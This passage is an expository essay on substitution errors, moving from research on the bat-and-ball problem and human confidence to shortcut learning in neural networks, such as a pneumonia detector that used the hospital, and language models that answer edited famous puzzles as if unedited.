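*Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) provides better evidence that the doubt is about the answer itself. People in the study gave a second answer after their first, and those who had said ten cents mostly chose something smaller. If they had only felt vaguely uneasy, they would have had little reason to choose a lower number, since far more of the possible answers are above ten cents than below it. Still, they were invited to reconsider, so their second guesses may reveal less about what they sensed the first time than about what they could work out when prompted.

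The psychologist André Mata objects that lower confidence is not the same as low confidence. In two studies from *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023), students took the three-item test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, and a general knowledge quiz. They were as confident in their wrong answers on the test as in their right answers on the quiz. In a third study, participants rated their confidence in wrong answers to such puzzles at an average of 6.27 on a scale from 1 to 9. People who had realised that they were wrong would presumably have given ratings below the midpoint.

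That third study also used a new kind of comparison problem, in which no answer comes to mind immediately. For example, a cake and a piece of fruit cost $8.47 together, and the cake costs $6.71. The arithmetic is harder than in the bat-and-ball problem, yet people solved an average of 2.44 out of three such problems, compared with 1.36 out of three conflict items. When they got one wrong, their confidence was close to the midpoint. Mata infers that a tempting wrong answer makes people confident in a way that an ordinary miscalculation does not.

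His fourth study estimates how strong the temptation is. Suppose a person resists it and answers correctly with probability C, and when they fail to resist, gives the tempting answer with probability A. On a control item the tempting answer is right, so

P(right on control item) = C + (1 − C)A, and P(wrong on conflict item) = (1 − C)A.

Subtracting the second from the first gives C, from which A can be calculated. The 139 students averaged 8.36 of ten control items right and 3.19 of ten conflict items, which gives a C of about 0.16 and an A of about 0.81. Students with a higher A, who were more tempted by the easy answer, were also worse at using their confidence to tell their right answers from their wrong ones on the conflict items, though the correlation was modest (−0.24).

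The average drop also hides differences between people. According to *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, a summary of later research on the same problem, most people who answered $10 to a version in whole dollars were 100 percent sure of their answer. They could not have been more confident on the control item, so they could not have shown a drop. In a sample like that one, average confidence could fall even though most of those who erred had no doubt.

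### First answers and considered answers

If System 2 corrects System 1, ten cents comes to mind first, and those who solve the problem then think again and replace it. Kahneman predicted that people would err more when something disrupts effortful thought, and on this problem they do. In *The unbearable burden of executive load on cognitive reflection*, Johnson, Tubau and De Neys (2014) had students remember a pattern of dots while they solved either the conflict item or the control item.

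| Memory task | Conflict item solved | Control item solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 97% |
| Three dots in a column | 16% | 100% |
| Four scattered dots | 3% | 100% |

The control item shows that the memory task did not stop people from reading or subtracting. But the groups were small. The percentages for the conflict item correspond to 6 of 26 students, 6 of 37 and 1 of 30.

This experiment shows that effort helps, but not that solvers started from the wrong answer. The two-response method tests directly whether they did. Participants first give whatever answer comes to mind. A tight deadline, often combined with a memory task, leaves them little chance to deliberate. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like. If solving the problem means correcting a first impulse, most people who solve it should give a wrong answer first and the right one second.

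Bago and De Neys (2017) found that many people who answered correctly after reflection had already given that answer under pressure. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, reported seven more studies, all on the bat-and-ball problem, that also cast doubt on the view that people reach the right answer by correcting a wrong first one. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, in *The smart intuitor*, found that cognitive ability correlated at 0.44 with answering correctly at once, but at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. This suggests that able reasoners mostly have better intuitions and are only slightly better at overruling bad ones.

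Andrew Meyer, who has studied the problem with Frederick, is sceptical. He told CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* that participants in this research answered several modified versions of the problem, and that many of the "intuitive" solutions came from later trials. Someone who has worked out two such puzzles can solve the next in seconds by subtracting and halving. They would be applying a method they had just learned, so their quick answer would be little evidence of what occurs to someone new to the problem.

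The dot experiment is relevant because each student solved only one test item. If half of those who normally solve the problem don't need to deliberate, about 11 or 12 percent of students, or three or four out of 30, should still solve it while remembering four dots. Only one did, but a result that low would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the experiment supports Meyer only weakly. Byrd's recordings of people thinking aloud tend to support the opposite view. He reports that between about 20 and 80 percent of correct answers to reflection tests came without reflection, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

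The two-response method also cannot fully rule out that people deliberated before giving their first answer. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) replies that shorter deadlines and heavier memory tasks typically leave the results unchanged. But he concedes that no theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation, so a critic can always say that the deadline was too long.

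Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) defend the older sequence on different grounds. They argue that people who solve the problem thought of ten cents first, and so know both the tempting answer and the correct one. This should make them especially confident. In three of Mata's four later studies, people were more confident in their correct answers when the problem was tricky than when it was straightforward. That fits the older sequence, but it would also happen if some of them had seen the puzzle before, since they too would know that the tempting answer is wrong.

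Response times don't settle whether people notice that they have substituted. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 students on the three-item test and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. On two of the three items, people who gave the correct answer did not take reliably longer than people who gave the tempting one. Some students may calculate quickly, while others may think hard and still get the answer wrong, or spend the time justifying the answer they already have.

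### Telling people that they are wrong

When Frederick introduced the three-item test in 2005, he assumed that noticing the error was the hard part. "Catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem," he wrote, a claim that *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* quotes and disputes. His later work with Meyer is the most thorough test of that assumption, and the results contradicted it. Meyer and Frederick (2023) report 59 studies with 72,310 participants, in which they tried many ways to get people to reconsider their answers. Most of the studies used the bat-and-ball problem.

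The researchers warned some participants that the problem was trickier than it looked. They told others that the answer was not $10 (these versions used a total of $110 and a difference of $100) and let them try again. They asked another group to consider whether the answer could be $5, which one addition confirms ($5 + $105 = $110). All the hints helped somewhat, but most people who received the $5 hint still answered $10. According to Byrd, nearly half of online participants kept the tempting answer even after the researchers told them it was wrong.

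Finally, Meyer and Frederick told participants that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter the number 5. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), 23 percent still got it wrong. In the summary that reports people's certainty, 18 percent entered $10.

Meyer and Frederick use the responses to hints to sort people into the reflective, who solve the problem at the first attempt, the careless, who solve it once they know that ten is wrong, and the hopeless, who can't or won't solve it even then. Only the careless fit Frederick's original assumption. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, also found that telling people they had erred produced a consistent improvement in only a few of them. Those few had slowed down more on conflict items before they got any feedback, which suggests that the early signs of conflict do mean something, at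 least in people able to act on them. (Teaching people how the problem works is a different kind of intervention from a warning.)

Some of this stubbornness is probably inattention. An online participant who recognises the puzzle, or stops reading after the third line, will type 10 whatever the fourth line says. Marginal Revolution suggests that a version with payment for correct answers would have been useful, but that the lack of payment probably does not account for the results. The 23 percent figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many people will defend the answer against an explicit correction.

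Meyer and Frederick ran another experiment that is harder to dismiss. They told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. They asked another group to solve the problem and give both prices, and most of that group also answered $100 and $10. They then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices thought so, but CUHK Business School reports that three-quarters of those who had produced the same prices themselves tried to justify the claim that the difference was $100.

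The people who produced the wrong prices do not seem to have made the mistake simply because they were worse at arithmetic. They made up more than half of their group, and three-quarters of them made the mistake. If they would have made it anyway, a similar share of the first group, at least 37 percent, should have made it too, but almost nobody did. Giving the answer seems to have impaired people's ability to check it.

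The experiment also counts against the idea that people simply drop the words "more than". Someone who had understood only that the bat cost $100 could comfortably have said that the prices differed by $90. Most people instead defended a difference of $100, as if they knew the problem required it. The question may have reminded them of the requirement, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it supports the subtraction explanation more than the misreading one.

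Meyer and Frederick found that people are especially likely to stick with the wrong answer when it is approximately correct. Prices of $100 for the bat and $10 for the ball add up to $110 and differ by $90, close to the required $100, so they pass a rough check. Meyer says that the only way to stop people from giving the intuitive answer was to change the question until the easy calculation gave an implausible result. For instance, if the bat cost only $20 more than the ball, subtraction would give a $90 ball and a $20 bat.

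Another of their problems shows how much accuracy depends on whether the easy calculation gives the right answer. If 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women smoke, what share of people smoke? Most people average 10 and 30 and answer 1 in 20, which would be right if no women smoked. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the correct answer is 1 in 15, which 7 percent of people gave. When the question was worded with "3 in 30 men" instead of "1 in 10", averaging 3 and 1 gave the correct answer, 2 in 30, and 49 percent solved it.

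### Silent substitution and System 2 as a corrector

The claim that people substitute without noticing doesn't distinguish between several things they might be aware of. People often know how they got the answer. Byrd notes that this is one of Meyer and Frederick's reasons for doubting that the bat-and-ball problem is a model case of System 1, whose workings are supposed to be hidden. But people don't notice that the subtraction doesn't answer the question. Some also feel doubt, which the confidence studies detect on average, though few seem to know that they are wrong, and many are certain that they are right. Kahneman and Frederick's claim therefore holds in a weaker form, that people fail to see that their answer doesn't match the question.

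A wrong answer that persists is not always a sign that someone failed to notice, either. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, ran five experiments with 5,908 people to find out when they correct their errors. They assumed that people weigh up the effort, so that someone makes a correction only if

P(success) × value of being right − cost of the effort

is large enough. In two of the experiments, they explained to participants why their first answer was wrong and then offered a choice between that answer, which was the default, and the right one. Nobody had to work anything out. Even so, people corrected fewer errors when correcting them carried an extra cost. Some of them knowingly left a wrong answer in place, which is neither substitution nor blindness to it.

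De Neys argues that the standard account of System 2 was never coherent. If System 2 steps in when System 1's answer conflicts with its own, it must already have worked out its own answer, and so must already be running. He also rejects the idea of a low-effort monitor. If a low-effort process can produce the right answer to compare with the tempting one, he argues, then the right answer didn't need much effort. But a monitor doesn't have to know the right answer to raise a doubt. It could respond to an unused phrase or an unusually complicated sentence, which would also explain why perceived difficulty predicts confidence so well. Such a monitor would be as lax as Kahneman supposed, because it would miss errors in problems that look simple.

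Deliberation does correct some errors. The two-response studies include people who go from wrong to right, and solving rates fell when students had dots to remember. The effect seems to be smaller across other problems, though. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limiting deliberation reduced accuracy on a wide range of classic tasks only from 62 to 52 percent. A more serious problem for the corrector account is that deliberation can also support the substituted answer. The people who argued that $100 and $10 differ by $100 were by then reasoning about the right question, but they were defending the answer they had already reached for the easier one.

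## Shortcut learning and why networks prefer easy features

The bat-and-ball problem has one right answer, but several rules may fit a network's training examples equally well, and nothing in the examples marks one as right.

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn by adding one requirement at a time. In their example, the network had to tell stars from moons. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The first requirement is that a rule gets the training pictures right. Some rules that meet it only memorise those pictures and fail on new ones. The second is that the rule also passes an in-distribution test, which rules based on position, the number of white pixels or shape would all do. The third is that the rule still works when conditions change,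 and only the intended rule, based on shape, does. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails when conditions change.

An out-of-distribution test exposes only some shortcuts. Moving the shapes around revealed the position rule, but a network that counted white pixels would have passed. To detect pixel counting, the researchers would have had to vary the sizes of the shapes.

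The network's design also matters. This one had three fully connected layers, so it could treat each pixel location separately and learn that white pixels at the top right mean "star". According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. They say a network's architecture, its training data, the loss function and the procedure that minimises the loss together determine which rule it learns.

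### The pneumonia detector that learned the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai scans, but only 1.2 percent of the NIH scans and 1.0 percent of the Indiana scans.

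They scored each network by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both institutions scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two places, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using the images, scored 0.861. This worked well because Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the scans with pneumonia and only 20 percent of those without it.

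The images contained enough information to identify the hospital. A separate network, trained for that purpose, recognised 99.95 percent of the NIH scans. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. This doesn't show that the pneumonia detector used the same information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In each set 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the institutions varied.

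| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the hospitals they were trained on. Their scores in Indiana seem to have fallen at the same time, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise. The rise at the training hospitals is much clearer evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

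The network trained on both institutions learned something besides which hospital a scan came from. On Mount Sinai scans alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805, about the same as a network trained only on Mount Sinai scans (0.802). Some of what it learned may have been another shortcut, since a network could also tell which department had taken a scan, and pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards than in the emergency department. Retellings of this case tend to overstate how much the network relied on the hospital. For example, The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), an article by three members of Geirhos's team, describes a classifier that "only looked at token types".

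### Who decides what is intended

Using the hospital to predict pneumonia made statistical sense. By Bayes' rule, a scan from a hospital where a third of scans show pneumonia is more likely to show it than an identical scan from one where about one in 80 does. People in the engineers-and-lawyers experiment went wrong by ignoring this kind of information. (Some of the difference between the hospitals was probably an artefact, because the Mount Sinai labels marked pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.) Using the hospital counts as a shortcut because the designers wanted a detector that would work at other hospitals.

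Geirhos and colleagues accept that what counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The Gradient adds that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape to position, although people would. Psychologists can specify the intended task more easily because they can state the target attribute in the question, though critics such as Hertwig and Gigerenzer dispute how people understand the words. A classifier gets only labels, which may fit several tasks.

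Another example from Zech and colleagues shows that out-of-distribution tests don't determine which rule is intended either. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is often visible in scans labelled as showing the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, this rule might do well on scans from new hospitals, but it would miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. To catch the problem, someone would have to think about what the detector is for and test it on patients without tubes.

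### Predictivity and feature availability

In the star-and-moon data, position and shape indicated the label equally well, so predictivity can't explain why the network learned position. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, study such preferences by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, from its feature availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. (To say that a network "prefers" a feature means only that its outputs depend more on that feature than on another.)

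They use artificial data so that they can set the two properties independently. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the intended or "core" feature. These numbers follow normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a variance of 1, and within each class they have a correlation σ. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, so the predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign is right:

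ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below μ.

The network does not receive z_s and z_c themselves. It receives a list x of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

in which w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification. Raising it makes the feature take up more of the input, as a larger object takes up more of a picture, but adds no information. The researchers can also make a feature harder to extract by nesting it, which means passing its part of the input through several layers of a random network. The information survives, but the trained network has to undo the scrambling.

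To find out which feature a trained network uses, they test it on n = 900 points spread evenly over the possible combinations of z_s and z_c. With the network's decisions ŷ coded as 1 or 0, its reliance on the shortcut feature is

reliance = (2/n) × (|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|).

A network's reliance on the shortcut feature is 1 if it uses only that feature, −1 if it uses only the intended feature, and 0 if it relies on both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. The subtraction is needed because the optimal classifier often uses the shortcut feature too.

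### How much use of a shortcut is rational

Suppose the shortcut feature has a predictivity of 0.85, the intended feature has a predictivity of 0.90, and the two correlate at 0.6 within each class. These are settings that Hermann and colleagues used. The means are then μ_s = 1.036 and μ_c = 1.282, and the optimal weights are in proportion to

w_s = μ_s − σμ_c = 1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282 ≈ 0.27,

w_c = μ_c − σμ_s = 1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036 ≈ 0.66.

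(These w's are weights on the hidden numbers, not the random directions above.) The accuracy of the optimal classifier is

Φ(√((w_sμ_s + w_cμ_c)/(1 − σ²))) = Φ(1.324) ≈ 90.7 percent.

Adding the shortcut feature therefore raises accuracy from 90.0 to 90.7 percent. The gain is small because the two features provide mostly the same information. If the shortcut feature's predictivity were only about 78 percent, the optimal classifier would ignore it.

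On the grid of test points, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that relied equally on both features would have a reliance of 0 and thus a shortcut bias of 0.67. The table compares how such rules perform on data like the training data and on data where the shortcut feature's link with the label is reversed, so that the feature indicates the wrong label 85 percent of the time.

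| Rule | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Statistically optimal | 90.7% | 74.9% |
| Equal reliance on both | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Shortcut feature only | 85.0% | 15.0% |

The first three rules would score almost the same on an ordinary test, but after the reversal one of them does no better than random guessing. The optimal classifier also loses almost 16 points. So even a network with no shortcut bias can fail badly when conditions change, because shortcut bias measures only reliance on the shortcut beyond what the training data justify.

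### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

Hermann and colleagues found this excess when they amplified the shortcut feature by a factor of 64 in data with the settings above. The networks relied on the feature more than the optimal classifier did. The amplification should have made no difference, because the optimal classifier can divide the feature by 64. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks preferred the amplified one, and with enough amplification they could prefer a less predictive feature. The shortcut bias was 0.53 in one network whose decision boundary the researchers plot.

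The bias was stronger in networks with more layers. It also depended on nonlinearity. Linear networks, in which each layer only takes weighted sums, showed relatively little bias. But a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which make a network nonlinear by replacing negative values with zero, was enough to produce it. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. Networks preferred a lightly scrambled feature to a deeply scrambled one.

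With pictures, an amplification much smaller than 64 was enough to bias a network towards the less predictive feature. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to predict the label. When the features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the shortcut feature grew with the size of the shape that carried it. With that shape four times the size of the other, the network was biased towards it even when it was less predictive. This may partly explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does.

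### Why scale matters to a nonlinear network

When a network trains on one example, its outputs for other examples change too. For a very wide network, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes these changes. It gives, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one moves the output for the other. The kernel has characteristic patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. If the network trains on squared error, the part of the labels that matches a pattern has a remaining error after time t of

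e^(−ηλt)

times the original error, where η is the learning rate. At ηt = 1, a pattern with λ = 5 has less than 1 percent of its error left, while a pattern with λ = 0.5 still has 61 percent. The network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

Hermann and colleagues use this kernel to study how sensitive a network is to each feature's scale. They assume that the examples in each class lie close together. A linear network then has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature makes this pattern stronger or weaker without changing its form, so it doesn't favour either feature. A ReLU network has two such patterns, and rescaling changes how they mix. The mixture favours the feature with the larger product αμ. In the example above, the network would favour the shortcut feature once the shortcut's amplification was more than 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24, times that of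 the intended feature.

This result gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size. The two features' sensitivities do not differ until the ninth derivative. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer. The experiments provide the evidence that the bias can be large.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption that each class is tightly packed, which they consider risky because real data are scattered. They study linear networks and clustered data, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut feature agrees with the label. Clusters with more examples produce patterns with larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut feature first.

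They also show that the shortcut feature's influence can outlast training. If the clusters' centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data is

π/(v + π),

where v is the average variance within the clusters. With v = 0.001, a cluster with 95 percent of the data gets a weight of 0.999 and one with 5 percent gets 0.98, so the imbalance hardly matters. With v = 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33.

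This is compatible with the finding that linear networks are relatively unbiased, because the two results concern different quantities. The formula of Lim and colleagues describes the linear rule that best fits the training data. Shortcut bias is only the reliance beyond the optimum, so much of this preference would not count as bias. For someone who wants the network to work on the rare clusters, the preference is harmful whether or not it counts as bias.

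They also propose a way to measure feature availability in real images, by calculating how closely a set of labels matches the kernel's top patterns. For two standard collections of photographs, one of birds and one of celebrities, the shortcut labels matched better than the true labels. Like accessibility in psychology, availability needs a separate measure, or the explanation is circular. This measure is only partly separate, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. But they did not calculate availability from those predictions, so the labels could have scored low. In another test, the measure rose as expected when they enlarged a patch that served as the shortcut feature.

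### Simplicity bias

Besides being amplified, a feature can be easy because it is simple. Standard training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. Many researchers had welcomed this bias as an explanation for why networks do well on new data instead of memorising their examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also prevent a network from learning useful features.

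The researchers measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. If positive examples have high values and negative examples have low ones, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, it takes four. The researchers trained networks on data with one single-cut feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Then they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples to see which ones the networks relied on. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them.

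The networks could learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple one, the same kind of network reached 100 percent accuracy with the same number of examples. The result was similar for images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had to rely on the photograph.

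In another experiment, the researchers made the simple feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100 percent. The networks scored between 94.0 and 94.9 percent, and fell to about 50 percent when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. The preference for the simple feature thus reduced accuracy even on an in-distribution test, where shortcuts typically do well. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not help, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

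### Gradient starvation

The networks had the capacity and the data to learn the complex features later in training, but they didn't. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an explanation called "gradient starvation". They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second, although either one is enough to identify the class. As the network learns the common feature, it classifies those examples correctly and has little left to learn from them. It then learns the rarer feature slowly, and never becomes very confident about an example that contains only that feature.

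The usual loss function for classifiers, cross-entropy, shows how this happens. Let m be the network's score for an example, counted as positive when it favours the correct class. The example then pushes on the score during training with a strength of

1/(1 + e^m).

At the start, when m = 0, the push has a strength of 0.5. Once a quickly learned feature has raised m to 5, the strength falls to 0.0067, about 75 times less. The other features in the same example get the same weakened push.

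In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem doesn't show which of them is responsible.

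Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a borrowed thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position in the book right, so nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess. They argue that the harm comes from failing to learn chess, since learning the arrows would be fine if the network learned chess too.

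Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores, which keeps the easy feature from pushing m so high that learning stops. They tested it on the task of telling coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but in only 10 percent of the test images. A normally trained network got 23.7 percent of the test images right, and one trained with the penalty got 68.4 percent. Networks trained without colour reached 73.0 percent. Both the normal and the penalised network learned to use colour. On test images that contained only colour, each scored 9.4 percent, as expected of networks that rely on colour when it usually mismatches the label. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

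However, the researchers tuned their method using the test conditions, which a designer who didn't know the shortcut could not do. Colour was also more predictive than shape in training, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong and shape could therefore be right at most 75 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a network can neglect a useful feature, but not that it prefers an easy feature to a more predictive one.

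Gradient starvation in this form can't fully explain shortcut bias either, because the theory concerns cross-entropy and Hermann and colleagues found the bias in networks trained on squared error. Lim and colleagues show that in a linear network trained on squared error, spectral decoupling leaves the balance between features unchanged. With cross-entropy, a very strong spectral decoupling penalty only shifts the balance to what squared error would have produced, which still favours the shortcut feature.

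### When more data help

If networks prefer simple rules only until the data justify a better one, the size of the training set should affect which feature they use. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this idea precise by treating learning as compression. Someone who wants to transmit the labels of N pictures can send a rule, followed by whatever extra information the recipient needs where the rule leaves the label uncertain. The total cost in bits is

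L + N × d,

where L is the length of the rule and d is the average extra information per picture. A shortcut has a small L and a larger d. If the intended rule is 1,000 bits longer but saves 0.1 bits per picture, it becomes the cheaper choice at 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 pictures. With fewer pictures, the shortcut is the rational choice for anyone who wants the shortest description.

The researchers tested the theory on coloured digits. With few examples, networks relied mainly on colour, and with more examples they switched to shape. A second version of the data contained watermarks, patterns of pixels that revealed which source an image came from and so helped predict its label. A network had to memorise many of these patterns to benefit from them. Networks trained on this version used shape at first, then switched to the watermarks once they had enough data. Collecting more data can therefore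 replace one shortcut with another that is harder to notice. Across the different versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

Part of this agreement is built into how the researchers estimate L. They use how quickly a network learns a feature by itself, so a feature that networks learn from few examples counts as simple by definition. The theory still had to predict when networks would switch between features that were present together, and it did so accurately. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change because it covers only rules that use one feature at a time.

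The theory may also explain why the networks relied on a feature that was 95 percent accurate and ignored perfectly predictive ones. The simple feature gave no information about the label in a tenth of the examples, so encoding the labels took an extra 0.1 bits per example on average. A more complex rule would therefore shorten the total description only if there were more than ten training examples for every extra bit in the rule. The training set may have been too small for that, even though it was large enough for networks to learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

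### From artificial data to photographs

Most of these experiments rely on features that the researchers built themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, so earlier studies used partly artificial data in which features are easier to define. Nobody can list all the features of a cow photograph in advance, let alone count the cuts that each one needs. The small models also contain only a few kinds of feature, cleanly separated, while the colour, texture and shape of a real object overlap.

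Hermann and colleagues tried to bridge the gap by training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combined a bird from one photograph with a background from another. The bird indicated the correct label 99 percent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the networks' errors on pictures where bird and background disagreed rose far more than an optimal classifier's would. The researchers concluded that the background is more available than the bird, meaning easier for the networks to extract. This result alone would repeat the circular argument, since they infer that the background is easy to extract from the networks' use of it. But they also changed the pictures directly, and the networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, when parts of the background were missing, or when the background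 was grey. This would be expected if networks rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds are easy to extract.

The same changes affected a network pretrained on ImageNet, though the pretraining seemed to help. Marty and colleagues suggest this is because a network that has learned about many kinds of images already contains much of what the intended rule requires, so it needs fewer new examples before that rule becomes worthwhile. But pretraining doesn't remove the problem. Lim and colleagues also used a pretrained network, and they found that shortcut labels had greater feature availability in it than the true labels.

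## Language models that answer a more familiar question

A classifier's labels may fit several tasks, but a language model receives its task in words. If the model's answer is wrong for the question asked but right for a different, well-known question, that is direct evidence that it answered the well-known question instead.

Researchers create such cases by editing famous puzzles so that the well-known answer is wrong. The original puzzle serves as a control item and the edited one as a conflict item. Some of these studies also compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

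### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known logic puzzles trivial with as small an edit to each as they could, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by 0 or 3, and for only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

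All ten models did worse on the easy versions. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Original puzzles solved | Unpuzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 87.6% | 74.2% |

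Human annotators also read most of the models' solutions. They judged that 31 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions, and 22 of o1's, were wrong and nearly identical to the solution of the original puzzle.

One of the unpuzzles is a version of the Linda problem. Its description of Linda ends by saying that she is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second is certain, but o1 chose the bank teller, explaining that a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts, although neither option was a conjunction. Someone who judged by resemblance would have answered correctly, since Linda resembles a feminist far more than a bank teller. Instead of making the mistake people usually make about Linda, o1 gave the textbook correction of it, which didn't apply to this question.

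These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in this way, because the items were chosen to fool models. Unpuzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if the models didn't.

Reasoning models mostly did better, but in the closest comparison, on a subset of 64 unpuzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53 percent and its reasoning version only 36 percent. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which reasoning models override the user's unusual conditions and go back to a familiar template. For example, given a simplified card-guessing problem, they assumed the two-card set-up of a more complex one.

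### Altered puzzles and riddles

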